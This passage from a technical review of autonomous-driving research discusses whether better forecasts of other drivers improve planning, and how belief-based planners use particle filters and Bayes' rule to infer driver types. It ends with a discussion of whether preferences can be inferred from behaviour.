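Distelzweig and colleagues illustrate the problem with an intersection where a pedestrian is crossing. The car avoided the pedestrian when it used DTPP's own inaccurate forecast of the scene, but hit them when it was given the scene's true future.

The scores without forecasts may exaggerate how much the learned forecasts helped. The researchers removed a forecast by replacing the predicted positions with zeros, and they describe no retraining afterwards. Zeros may be unlike any input the planner was trained on, so part of the drop in scores could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing forecast.

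### Can a planner mishandle a perfect forecast?

The same worry applies to the perfect forecasts. A planner that learned to drive with rough forecasts may have learned to compensate for their errors, for instance by keeping extra distance where they tend to be wrong. When it receives perfect forecasts, it may keep compensating for errors that are no longer there.

DTPP's open-loop score, which measures how closely its plan matches what the human driver did, supports this suspicion. It was 67.1 with learned forecasts, 56.5 with none and 32.5 with perfect ones. The drop to far below the no-forecast score suggests that the true future misled DTPP, because its score would have stayed about the same if it had merely ignored the better information. In the interactive scenarios, DTPP had fewer collisions and near misses with perfect forecasts, so it must have lost points on other parts of the score.

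Distelzweig and colleagues consider only a different explanation, that simulated traffic behaves unlike the real traffic on which the planners trained. They argue against it by noting that perfect forecasts brought no real improvement even when the surrounding cars replayed recorded drives. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address the possibility that a planner has adapted to its own forecasting mistakes. Ruling that out would require training the planners on perfect forecasts from the start.

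The closest thing to a check is PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner included as a baseline. It generates 15 ways of following its lane by combining five speeds with three sideways positions, simulates each against a constant-velocity forecast of the other cars, and picks the best. It should make good use of a better forecast, because its scoring rule closely resembles the benchmark's own and it has no learned behavior to unlearn. On the ordinary benchmark with replayed traffic, it scored 41.1 with no forecast, 92.8 with the constant-velocity forecast and 93.8 with the other cars' true future movements. The constant-velocity forecast therefore produced about 98% of the improvement that a perfect forecast did.

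That result answers the objection for ordinary driving. It can't answer it for the interactive benchmark, because other cars there react to the plan, and PDM-Closed fixes its forecast before choosing one. The cleanest test therefore covers only the traffic in which forecasts matter least.

PDM-Closed also only considers staying in its lane, which Distelzweig and colleagues think is a more important limitation. It therefore gains nothing from knowing that a driver in the next lane will make room. The researchers added proposals that follow the other lanes along the route and kept the same scoring method. With 60 proposals, the score on the interactive benchmark rose from 41.9 to 63.7, a far larger gain than any of the better forecasts brought. With 60 proposals of the original kind, it reached only 43.0. On the ordinary benchmark, the extra proposals lowered the score slightly, from 92.3 to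 91.6.

These findings show that several existing planners can't use better forecasts to drive better, but they don't show that knowing what other drivers will do is useless. That knowledge also has little chance to help in the simulated traffic, because cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model never close a gap to shut out a merging driver.

### Larger models forecast better and drive better

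In the same experiments, open-loop and closed-loop tests ranked two planners in opposite orders. GameFormer scored 76.3 in open loop but 35.0 when it drove in reactive traffic, while PDM-Closed scored 42.5 in open loop and 92.3 in reactive traffic.

Researchers at Waymo, which operates robotaxis, found much closer agreement. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 versions of one transformer, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on data from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Each model used five seconds of history to predict the next eleven seconds for eight road users together. Forecasting errors fell steadily as the researchers increased training computation, model size and data together.

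They then briefly trained the models further, by the same amount for every size, to plan a path for the ego vehicle along a given route. In the simulator, some of the surrounding vehicles replayed recordings and others were controlled by learned models that could react. Ten times a second, the planner sampled 128 possible futures for the ego vehicle, chose one close to the average of the rest, and executed its first tenth of a second. The researchers also adjusted the planners to be about equally assertive, so that a model wouldn't appear safer just because it drove more cautiously. The number of failed 30-second scenarios fell as training compute grew, much as the forecasting error did.

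Baniodeh and colleagues say their results disagree with earlier studies because those studies compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective, any of which might help one score and hurt the other. For example, GameFormer is a neural network that imitates people, while PDM-Closed is a set of rules. The Waymo study varied only scale. A lower forecasting error is therefore some evidence that a larger version of the same model will drive better, but it would be a poor guide for choosing between two unrelated systems.

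The agreement is only limited evidence that better forecasts make the car drive better. A scenario counted as a failure if the policy caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. The two progress criteria measure closeness to the recording, as the forecasting error does, so some agreement is to be expected. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting other vehicles better, because the same network forecasts the others and plans for the ego vehicle, and more compute may have improved both. The researchers caution that their range of compute is too narrow to establish a mathematical law linking compute to driving performance.

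A smaller experiment in the same study points to a different benefit from forecasting others. The researchers trained models only on the paths of the other road users and then asked them to predict the ego vehicle. The models did reasonably well, and ten miles of watching other drivers were worth two to three miles of recorded driving by the ego vehicle itself. Predicting other people's driving seems to teach a network something about how to drive, even if nobody uses the predictions on the road. (The cars that did the watching were Waymo's own, so the observed traffic resembles the traffic around the ego vehicle more than footage from elsewhere would.)

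### The same error, with more or fewer crashes

Two models with the same open-loop error can also crash at different rates. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) trained models to predict the ego vehicle's path, then had the vehicle follow the prediction while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. When the vehicle followed one prediction for the full six seconds, ordinary training and closed-loop training gave almost the same collision rate on nuScenes, 2.97% and 2.96%. When the model made a new prediction every half second, the rates were 3.95% and 3.08%. With the same half-second updates, closed-loop training reduced collisions by 35% and 17% on two other datasets.

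Ordinary training uses only recorded positions, where a human driver put the car. When the model drives, a small error leaves the car somewhere slightly different, and the next prediction has to start from there. In closed-loop training, the model follows its own prediction for a while, then predicts again from wherever the car has ended up. The human driver's path is still the correct answer, so the model is also trained to steer back towards it.

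An earlier design by the same group had a larger effect in dense traffic. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, tested it on drone recordings of a busy intersection. With ordinary training, the collision rate rose as the car revised its plan more often, from 1.4% with a single prediction to 10.1% with a new one every second. With closed-loop training, the rate at one-second updates was 2.1%. On nuScenes, closed-loop training cut collisions at that update rate from 2.7% to 2.0%, but the two models stayed equally close to the recorded path throughout, so measuring only distance from the recording would have missed the improvement.

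Both studies concern predictions of the ego vehicle's own path, and the surrounding cars couldn't respond to it, so the studies don't measure what a better estimate of another driver would add. But they show why high agreement with recordings is weak evidence for a system that uses such estimates. *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a lane-change system that infers whether the driver behind a gap is aggressive, normal or conservative. The system's decision model matched recorded drivers' choices between changing lane and staying put with 96.98% accuracy. If the test data had the same mix of choices as the whole dataset, always answering "stay" would have scored about 69%. The accuracy figure measures imitation of recorded decisions, so it doesn't establish that a car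 using the model would drive better.

### Scoring a forecast by its effect on the driving

If errors measured in metres are a poor guide, evaluators could score forecasts by how well a car drives with them. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) connected three forecasting models in turn to one fixed planner and ran it on 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes. They scored the driving on collisions, comfort and travel time, and computed how strongly each forecast measure correlated with the driving score. They reversed the sign of the error, so a positive correlation would mean that the car drove better when the error was smaller. For average displacement error the correlations were −0.34, −0.37 and −0.40, so the car tended to drive worse in scenarios where the forecasts were more accurate.

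Da and colleagues correctly conclude that low forecasting error doesn't imply good driving, but their result doesn't show that an accurate forecasting model makes a car drive worse. They calculated each correlation across scenarios for a single model, so it reflects differences between scenes, not between models. In a traffic jam, for example, the surrounding cars barely move, so they are easy to forecast, and the automated car makes slow progress. This alone could produce a negative correlation. Their figures are consistent with this explanation, since lower error also went with lower efficiency.

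Their alternative measure combines error with the spread of the forecasts. A small network estimates the probability $P_c$ that a scene is critical, meaning that a collision is a real possibility, and the score is

$$\text{score} = P_c \times \text{spread} - (1-P_c)\times \text{average displacement error}$$

Suppose one model's forecasts have a spread of 0.35 and an error of 1 metre, and another's have a spread of 0.06 and an error of half a metre. In a critical scene with $P_c = 0.9$, the first model scores about 0.22 and the second about 0. In a quiet scene with $P_c = 0.1$, the first scores about −0.87 and the second −0.44. The more varied forecasts therefore score higher when a nearby driver might do several things, and the more precise ones score higher when everyone is cruising.

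This score correlated positively with driving performance for all three models (+0.22, +0.27 and +0.18), but it accounted for only 3% to 7% of the variation in how well the car drove. The spread alone correlated more strongly, but in opposite directions for different models (−0.59, +0.61 and −0.59). Rewarding spread could also give points to a model for predicting that a car might go anywhere. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the measure to places that a vehicle could physically reach, which would exclude only physically impossible forecasts.

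Scoring each vehicle's forecast separately also leaves out how the forecasts depend on each other. Suppose a model predicts two equally likely futures at a junction. In one, the ego vehicle goes and the cross traffic yields. In the other, the ego vehicle waits and the cross traffic goes. If the model instead treated the two as independent, all four combinations would have a probability of 25%. Each forecast would still be 50% go and 50% wait, so any measure that scores vehicles one at a time would give the same result. But when the planner evaluates going now, the predicted chance that the cross traffic also goes would rise from zero to 50%.

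Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, performed this operation on a small forecasting model's output and gave the same planner both the original and altered versions, using 1,400 recorded scenarios and twelve training runs. The planner's choice changed in 3.0% of cases. It changed in 8.1% in a second setting, where the planner gave much more weight to futures that closely matched the plan it was considering. The estimated costs changed in 87.9% of cases in the second setting, but mostly for plans that the planner would have rejected anyway.

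The linked forecasts did not lead to clearly better choices. In the second setting, unlinked forecasts did better in eleven of the twelve runs, although most of that advantage disappeared when Wang adjusted for how strongly each version concentrated on a few futures. In one scenario, the planner with linked forecasts accelerated at 2 m/s² and covered 57 metres in six seconds, while the planner with unlinked forecasts accelerated at 1 m/s² and covered 40. The slower plan was better when measured against the recorded traffic. But recorded cars can't respond to the plan, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a real driver would have braked for the faster car.

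## What does a planner gain from keeping probabilities over driver types?

iPLAN's policy receives one style code for each neighbouring car, with no separate number for how reliable the code is. This matters when a driver's motion fits two very different characters. If the driver behind a gap may be timid or aggressive and nothing yet settles which, a single estimate may land halfway, on "ordinary", and be wrong in both cases. The planner could instead keep a probability for each possibility and revise the probabilities as the car moves. Engineers call such a distribution a belief.

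### Planning when part of the state is hidden

The usual framework for planning with beliefs is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a program has the full state of the world. It picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. In a POMDP, the program receives observations that reveal only part of the state. Sunberg and Kochenderfer define a POMDP by seven parts, which look like this in their motorway problem:

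- The states contain every car's position and velocity, plus the hidden parameters of every other driver.
- The actions are the ego vehicle's choices, at most ten at each step. Nine combine a speed change (up, down or none) with a lane change (left, right or none), and the tenth is braking.
- The transition model gives the probability of each next state. Here it consists of the IDM, the lane-change model MOBIL and some random noise.
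- The reward is 1 for reaching the left lane in time, minus a penalty for unsafe events.
- The observations contain the cars' positions and velocities, but not the hidden parameters.
- The observation model gives the probability of each observation in each state. Here the sensors are exact.
- The discount factor sets how much later rewards count.

The program's record of observations keeps growing, so the program summarizes it in a belief, a probability distribution over possible states, and bases each decision on that. A policy assigns an action to every belief, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

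### From 50% to 90% in two observations

The program updates its belief with Bayes' rule. If $b(\theta)$ is the current probability that a driver is of type $\theta$, and $p(o\mid\theta)$ is the probability that such a driver would produce the observation $o$, the new probability is

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{p(o\mid\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(o\mid\theta')\,b(\theta')}$$

Suppose there are two types of driver, those who will yield and those who won't, and the planner starts by giving each a probability of 50%. The other car then slows slightly, which is three times as likely from a driver who will yield. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so the probability that the driver will yield rises to 75%. If the car slows again in the same way, the odds become 9:1 and the probability 90%. An observation three times as likely from a driver who won't yield would bring it back to 75%, and one equally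 likely from both types would leave it unchanged. How much the probability changes therefore depends on the evidence, unlike in iPLAN's soft update.

*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) simulates a merge in which the program starts with equal probabilities that the other driver is cautious or aggressive. When the two cars come close, a cautious driver aims for a speed below the ego vehicle's and an aggressive driver for a speed above it. The program calculates the other car's acceleration from its change in speed and compares it with what each type would do.

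Bayes' rule in this form treats each observation as independent evidence. That is correct in Qi and colleagues' simulator, which draws a new value for the random part of the driver's acceleration every 0.05 seconds. But a person who brakes for one second produces twenty readings from a single decision. If each reading favoured "yielding" by three to one, together they would multiply the odds of yielding by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

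A planner can also keep probabilities at two levels. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) describes a planner that keeps probabilities over intentions and, within each intention, over ways of carrying it out. For example, a yielding driver may slow gradually or brake suddenly. Suppose the planner gives these probabilities of 80% and 20%, then observes an abrupt slowdown, which has a likelihood of 0.1 under gradual slowing and 0.9 under sudden braking. The likelihood under yielding is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If the likelihood under not yielding is 0.05, a prior probability of yielding of 50% rises to 84%. Within yielding, the probability of sudden braking rises from 20% to 69%.

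### Thousands of guesses per driver

Two types need only two probabilities, but Sunberg and Kochenderfer's drivers have eight parameters each. A grid with ten values per parameter would need 100 million probabilities for every car. A particle filter replaces the grid with a few thousand complete guesses, called particles, each with a weight. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, describe the procedure, which the program repeats for every car at every time step:

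1. It draws a new set of particles from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights. This is called resampling. Good guesses get copied and poor ones tend to disappear.
2. It adds a little random noise to 10% of the new particles.
3. For each particle, it simulates the car one step ahead, as if the guess were right.
4. It gives each particle a new weight according to how closely the simulated speed matches the observed one, and cuts the weight sharply if the simulated car is in the wrong lane.

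The earlier car-following example shows the effect. Its timid, normal and aggressive drivers are all travelling at 25 m/s, 40 metres behind another car. After one simulation step of 0.75 seconds, the timid driver would be doing 24.1 m/s, the normal driver 24.7 and the aggressive driver 25.7. Suppose the observed speed is 25.5 m/s, and speeds vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. If the filter had 1,000 particles of each type, the next 3,000 would include about 2,270 aggressive, 680 normal and 50 timid ones. After a single reading, the driver is very unlikely to be timid but could still be normal.

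Step 2 adds noise because resampling can only copy existing guesses. After many rounds, every particle might be a copy of the same early guess, and the filter couldn't recover if that guess were wrong. In the 2017 design, the noise is proportional to the particles' current spread, so it shrinks as they converge and would give little protection if they all settled on a wrong guess.

### Three lane changes in a kilometre

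In their later study, Sunberg and Kochenderfer asked how much such a filter helps a car that has to make three lane changes within 1,000 metres. The simulation has up to ten vehicles on the stretch of road around the ego vehicle, and the filter keeps 5,000 particles for each driver. The simulated drivers never crash, so an episode counts as unsafe if any vehicle brakes harder than 4 m/s² or drops below 15 m/s.

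All the planners use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and explores the promising ones further. They differ in how they treat the hidden parameters, and two of them are the baselines described at the start.

| Planner | Treatment of other drivers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Normal drivers | Gives every driver the same "normal" parameters | Often reached the lane, with many unsafe events |
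| No learning | Draws each driver's character afresh at every step | Safe, but never reached the lane in more than 80% of runs |
| Average estimate | Filters, then plans as if the average of the particles were the truth | Usually better than both baselines, but still overconfident |
| QMDP | Plans with samples from the whole belief, as if the truth will be known after one step | Better than the average estimate |
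| POMCPOW | Keeps the uncertainty at later steps of the plan too | As good as QMDP or better |
| Upper bound | Has the true parameters | As good as all the others or better |

Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested each planner with five different penalties for unsafe events, running 5,000 simulations for each combination. The resulting curves of success against safety let them compare planners without deciding how many hard brakes a successful lane change is worth. Compared with the first two planners, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%, though a single penalty setting wouldn't necessarily achieve both.

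A planner that uses only the average estimate can be overconfident, because the average of several possible drivers may be safe to move in front of even when some of those drivers are not. Suppose the belief about a driver is half timid and half aggressive, and the ego vehicle could move in 22 metres ahead, with both vehicles travelling at 25 m/s. Averaging the two sets of parameters gives the normal driver, who would brake at 3.6 m/s² according to the IDM. The move looks safe because this is below the limit of 4 m/s². An aggressive driver would brake at only 0.9 m/s², but a timid one would brake at 4.5 m/s². The move therefore has a 50% chance of causing an unsafe event, while the planner that uses the average estimates the chance at about zero.

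A heavier penalty for unsafe events should make a planner safer but somewhat less successful. For the average-estimate and normal-driver planners, one point on the curve broke this pattern. Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute this to a more cautious car staying on the road longer, which gives it more chances to meet a situation that its inaccurate model doesn't predict. Hard brakes per kilometre kept falling as the penalty rose, which fits that explanation.

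### When the average is good enough

The value of keeping the full belief depended on whether a driver's traits were correlated. When one "aggressiveness" value set all eight parameters, the average estimate, QMDP and POMCPOW performed about equally well and nearly matched the upper bound. In that case, speed alone is enough to infer the other traits, so a few observations narrow the belief and bring its average close to the truth.

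When the eight parameters varied independently, QMDP did much better than the average estimate, and POMCPOW did much better than QMDP. In this case, a planner can't predict from a car's cruising speed how its driver will react to a cut-in, so it has to allow for different reactions until the driver's behavior reveals more. Even POMCPOW fell well short of the upper bound, but these planners steadily closed the gap as the correlation between the parameters increased from 0 to 1.

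The POMCPOW and QMDP planners were fairly robust to wrong assumptions about whether driver traits are correlated. Their performance didn't fall abruptly when they assumed independent traits and the true traits were correlated, or when they assumed correlated traits and the true traits were independent.

A wrong assumption about the range of drivers was more serious, but only when the assumed range was too narrow. Sunberg and Kochenderfer kept the planner's prior fixed and varied the spread of the true drivers around the normal values, from a fifth of the assumed range to twice that range. At twice the range, a driver's time headway could be anything from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, while the planner allowed only for 1 to 2. All the planners then did considerably worse, both in absolute terms and relative to the upper bound. When the true drivers were less varied than the prior, the planners lost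 little. A filter that starts with too many possibilities can discard the wrong ones, but it has no particles for a driver outside its range. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore advise choosing a prior that is too wide rather than too narrow.

All these gains come from a favourable test, in which the filter predicts each car with the same IDM and MOBIL formulas that drive the simulated traffic. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the driver models the study's main weakness, because the models were developed for large-scale traffic flow and leave out intentions that change during a drive.

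In *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022) used a particle filter to estimate whether the driver behind a gap would cooperate with a merging car, and passed the estimate to a POMCPOW planner. They ran 500 trials per method, half with a fully cooperative driver and half with one who ignored the merging car. With the uncooperative driver, 65.2% of trials ended in hard braking when the planner always assumed cooperation, and none did when it used the filter. But none did when the planner always assumed the worst either, and that planner also merged quickly, because its assumption made it accelerate into the gap ahead of the other car. The trials therefore show that assuming cooperation is dangerous, but not that estimating it is better than always assuming the worst.

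### Filtering recorded drivers

Real drivers don't follow the IDM exactly, so a filter has to work with a model that is somewhat wrong. Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020), in *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction*, tested this on recordings from a congested American highway (NGSIM) and from German highways with freer traffic (highD). Their filter estimated two numbers per driver: the desired speed, and how randomly the driver accelerates. The other IDM parameters stayed at standard values. For 15 scenarios from each dataset, they simulated 20 cars for five seconds with the estimated parameters and measured the position error at the end, in metres:

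| Model | NGSIM | highD |
|---|---|---|
| IDM with filtered parameters | 5.90 | 8.02 |
| Constant speed | 6.24 | 2.42 |
| IDM with one set of parameters fitted to many drivers | 7.34 | 35.13 |
| Neural network trained to imitate drivers | 10.42 | 13.63 |
| IDM with standard parameters | 27.78 | 18.30 |

Using a filter to estimate the IDM's parameters for each driver cut its error by more than half on highD and by almost four fifths on NGSIM, compared with the standard parameters. But the filtered model beat a constant-speed forecast by only a third of a metre on NGSIM, where results varied by about 2 metres between scenarios, and did much worse than that forecast on highD. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the fixed headway and minimum gap may be the cause, and propose estimating those too. The filter also appears to have learned from the same five seconds that the model then reproduced.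 If so, the errors measure how well the IDM can fit a driver after the fact, and its errors in real forecasts would probably be larger.

The filtered model avoided collisions. In the NGSIM scenarios, simulated cars that kept a constant speed collided 113 times and cars driven by the neural network collided 53 times, while the IDM rules out collisions by design.

In the longer 2021 version, Bhattacharyya and colleagues extended the method to 87 recorded vehicles at a merge. They also showed 21 people videos, some replaying real traffic and others showing simulated drivers with filtered parameters. The viewers told them apart with 55.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. This is evidence that the filtered drivers look realistic as a group, but it doesn't establish that the filter identified any one driver correctly.

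### Faster planners, and more than one driver

The amount of computation required held back belief-based planning for a long time. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) points out that a plan that tracks a set of particles must simulate all of them at every future step. Ordinary tree search simulates one state per step, so using 64 particles takes 64 times as much work per step.

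Qi and colleagues used a simulated ramp merge to measure what a planner can gain from keeping probabilities over driver types. They ran each planner 600 times, with equal numbers of cautious and aggressive drivers, and no planner caused a collision.

| Planner | Merged ahead of the other car | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the worst case | 1.0% | 0.05 s |
| Models reactions, with both types equally likely throughout | 24.6% | 0.43 s |
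| Updates the belief along every branch of the plan | 43.0% | 1.15 s |

Half of the drivers were willing to yield, so 43% is probably close to the best a safe planner could do. Unlike the planner above it, the last planner uses what it has already observed and anticipates what it will observe later, including how its own moves will reveal the other driver's type. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

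The belief-updating planner took 1.15 seconds on a laptop to choose an action for the next 0.05 seconds. Qi and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose which planner to use at each step. The network chose the belief-updating planner in only 1.4% of steps, and the car still merged ahead in 44.8% of runs. The average time per decision fell to 0.31 seconds, which is still too slow for a 0.05-second step.

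*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) speeds up planning by using the QMDP shortcut and reorganising the calculation for ordinary processors. Its planner draws 64 possible futures from a belief and takes 9 to 14 milliseconds, or 65 with forecasting included, compared with 503 for an earlier serial planner. On a standard set of 1,118 recorded scenes with reactive traffic, the two planners scored 93.2 and 93.0, so the gain is mostly in speed. PDM-Hybrid, which builds on the rule-based PDM-Closed, scored 92.1. On a set of difficult scenes, the Vec-QMDP planner scored 84.2 and PDM-Hybrid 76.1, but these two planners differ in much besides the belief, so the belief may not explain all of this sizeable gap.

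Jin and colleagues' planner keeps probabilities over the paths that other vehicles may take, not over their drivers' types. These probabilities come from a neural network that forecasts several paths for each vehicle. Within a plan, each of these vehicles follows its sampled path whatever the ego vehicle does, so the planner can't represent a driver who makes room because the ego vehicle has started to move over.

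Several other recent planners keep beliefs about the drivers themselves. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate belief about each surrounding driver's type, whereas most earlier planners of this kind handled one other car in one lane. With two types per driver, three drivers make eight combinations and ten make 1,024. A neural network cut the solving time by a factor of 2.5 by predicting which manoeuvres were worth considering. The planner does not model how other drivers react to one another.

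The planner in *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) estimates one trait per driver as a bell curve and requires a safety margin that grows in proportion to the curve's variance. The car therefore keeps its distance from a driver it has just met and moves closer as its estimate becomes more certain. In simulation, it completed 94.6% of merges and 93.2% of crossings at junctions without signals, with collision rates of 1.2% and 1.4%, the best results of the methods compared. The analysis assumes that the trait stays fixed and that the variance accurately reflects the estimate's error. If the variance were too low, the margin would shrink too early.

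*DriveMind* (2026) replaces numerical types with written interpretations of the scene. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, maintains several of these interpretations, each with a weight, and the car's path depends on the whole set. Nearly all of this evidence is from simulation. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (Knaup, D'sa and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, testing a belief-based merging planner on small model cars, some of them driven by people.

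### A belief or a single code?

A belief records how uncertain the planner is about a driver's type, which a single estimate does not. iPLAN can give nearly the same code to a car that has just appeared and to one that has driven ordinarily for some time, whereas a belief would be wide for the first and narrow for the second. Kruse and colleagues' filter shows a milder form of this advantage. If the merging car is 3 seconds from the merge point and the main-road car is 4, every driver with a cooperation level above 0.75 yields. After a driver yields, the belief can stay spread between 0.75 and 1, as the evidence warrants, whereas a single estimate has to pick one value.

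A learned code can also represent some uncertainty, since the network could use one of the code's eight numbers for this. But iPLAN's decoder makes only one forecast per car, so training does little to produce such an encoding.

A learned code takes much less computation than a particle filter. iPLAN's encoder runs a network with a few thousand weights once per car at each step, while Sunberg and Kochenderfer's filter simulates 5,000 particles per car. Bhattacharyya and colleagues needed 30 seconds on an eight-core processor to filter 20 cars over 5 seconds of traffic, which is six times slower than real time. Much of that time is probably due to unoptimized research software, given how far Jin and colleagues sped up planning.

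A particle filter needs a model of how each type of driver behaves and a prior over the types. If both are good, it works from the first observation without training. A learned code needs many recorded or simulated drives, but it could capture driving habits that no formula includes. Both methods usually assume that a driver's character stays fixed during the encounter.

A planner can also give a high probability to a wrong type, because the probabilities add up to 1 even when no type fits. Suppose a driver does something very unusual, with a likelihood of 0.001 under "aggressive" and 0.0001 under "timid". Starting from 50/50, Bayes' rule gives a 91% belief in "aggressive", although neither type describes the driver. The denominator, here 0.00055, would show the poor fit, but the update discards it after dividing by it.

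Researchers haven't settled whether a belief over driver types or a learned code makes a car drive better, because the studies described here don't test both with the same planner in the same traffic. The contrast between Sunberg and Kochenderfer's large gains and the weak results for iPLAN's style module may come more from the tests than from the methods. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's filter had the correct formulas for every driver, whereas iPLAN's style module could add little in the simulator used to test it.

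## Can past motion settle what another driver will do?

A particle filter and a learned code both depend on the observation history, so neither can distinguish two drivers who have moved in the same way. Drivers with quite different habits often move alike because steady traffic gives them little reason to act differently.

### Different drivers, identical motion

Suppose two drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, each behind a car that holds 25 m/s. One keeps a time headway of 1.5 seconds and a standstill gap of 2 metres, so the desired gap is 2 + 1.5 × 25 = 39.5 metres. The other keeps a headway of 1.42 seconds and a standstill gap of 4 metres, which gives the same desired gap, 4 + 1.42 × 25 = 39.5 metres. If their other parameters are the same, they will drive identically for as long as the traffic keeps its speed, and an observer could not tell them apart even after following them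 for an hour.

In steady following, the acceleration and the closing speed are both zero. Putting those zeros into the IDM, with its usual exponent of 4, gives the gap at which a driver settles:

$$g = \frac{g_0 + Tv}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}}$$

With a desired speed of 33.3 m/s, both drivers settle 47.8 metres behind the car ahead. One steady speed gives the observer one equation with three unknowns, $g_0$, $T$ and $v_0$. Other speeds would help, because at 10 m/s the first driver would settle at about 17.1 metres and the second at 18.3. But the maximum acceleration $a$ and the comfortable braking rate $b$ are not in the equation, so the observer can't infer them from steady following at any speed.

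A driver's maximum acceleration $a$ and comfortable braking rate $b$ matter as soon as the car ahead slows. Two drivers might have the same desired speed and the same desired gap of 39.5 metres, but one has the timid driver's $a$ and $b$ (0.8 and 1.0 m/s²) and the other the aggressive driver's (2.0 and 3.0 m/s²). Both are following 47.8 metres behind the leader at 25 m/s. If the leader is suddenly 5 m/s slower, the timid driver brakes at 3.6 m/s² and the aggressive driver at 2.3 m/s². The timid driver brakes harder at first to avoid an emergency later.

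In slow traffic, a driver's desired speed has almost no effect on their motion, so it is hard to infer. At 10 m/s, the speed term of the IDM is 0.017 for a desired speed of 27.8 m/s and 0.004 for one of 38.9 m/s. With the normal driver's maximum acceleration $a$ of 1.4 m/s², this difference changes the acceleration by less than 0.02 m/s² and the steady following gap by about 10 centimetres. On an empty road at 25 m/s, the same two drivers would accelerate at 0.5 and 1.2 m/s².

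The cooperation level in Bouton and colleagues' merging model is even harder to infer, because it affects a driver's motion only when a merging car approaches. Until then, every cooperation level produces the same motion, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged. Before then, a filter could only guess at the level from something visible, such as headway, and only if that is correlated with cooperation in real drivers.

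This doesn't make a forecast less accurate while conditions stay the same, because indistinguishable drivers will then behave the same way. It starts to matter when the automated vehicle plans to change the conditions, for instance by merging in front of one of those drivers.

### Behaviour and what a driver wants

Even a complete record of a driver's behaviour would not settle what the driver wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation could work out the person's preferences. They split the person into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a decision procedure $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, haste and bias. The behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$, and the observer has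 to infer both $R$ and $p$ from $\pi$.

Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. To prove it, they pair the reward function with a decision procedure that ignores it and always produces the behaviour in question. For example, a driver who closes the gap whenever somebody tries to merge may want to stay ahead and be acting sensibly to do so. The driver may instead want to let people in but reliably do the opposite, or want nothing in particular and close gaps by reflex. All three explanations predict the same driving.

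Scientists normally choose the simplest account, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The reflex account needs little more than a program for the behaviour itself, and so does an account in which the person's only wish is to do exactly what they do. A sensible account has to be longer, they argue, because it also contains information about which habits are mistakes. And reversing the sign of both the reward and the procedure turns any sensible account into one of about the same length with the opposite preferences. Whatever a machine then does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

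The claim about length is the weakest step. Human behaviour is complicated, so a sensible account of it could be very long and still be the shortest program that generates it. A similar argument would also count against physics, because "laws" that list every event fit the evidence perfectly, yet physicists still use simplicity to choose between theories. The sign reversal is harder to answer, because the reversed account is hardly longer than the original. Ruling it out requires an assumption about people, such as that drivers mostly act in line with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can solve the problem, but argue that observation alone can't supply them.

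The theorem matters less for a merging car than it may seem to, because the car needs to know whether a gap will close and doesn't need to know whether the other driver is acting from impatience or reflex. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, and anybody who wants only predictions can use either. Likewise, *preferences as an instinctive stance* treats attributing preferences to people as a way to find out what they want and satisfy it, not as a way to predict them better.

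An automated car never has the complete record of behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann assume their observer has. It sees a few seconds of behaviour in one or two situations, and explanations that fit those seconds can lead to different predictions for the next situation. If a driver sped up when the automated car signalled, impatience would imply that the driver will do it again, but keeping pace with the car ahead would not. Planners that model other drivers as rational pursuers of a reward use that reward to forecast behaviour in new situations, so their forecasts rest partly on an assumption about rationality that the observed seconds can't confirm.

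### How much of a driver's behaviour belongs to the driver?

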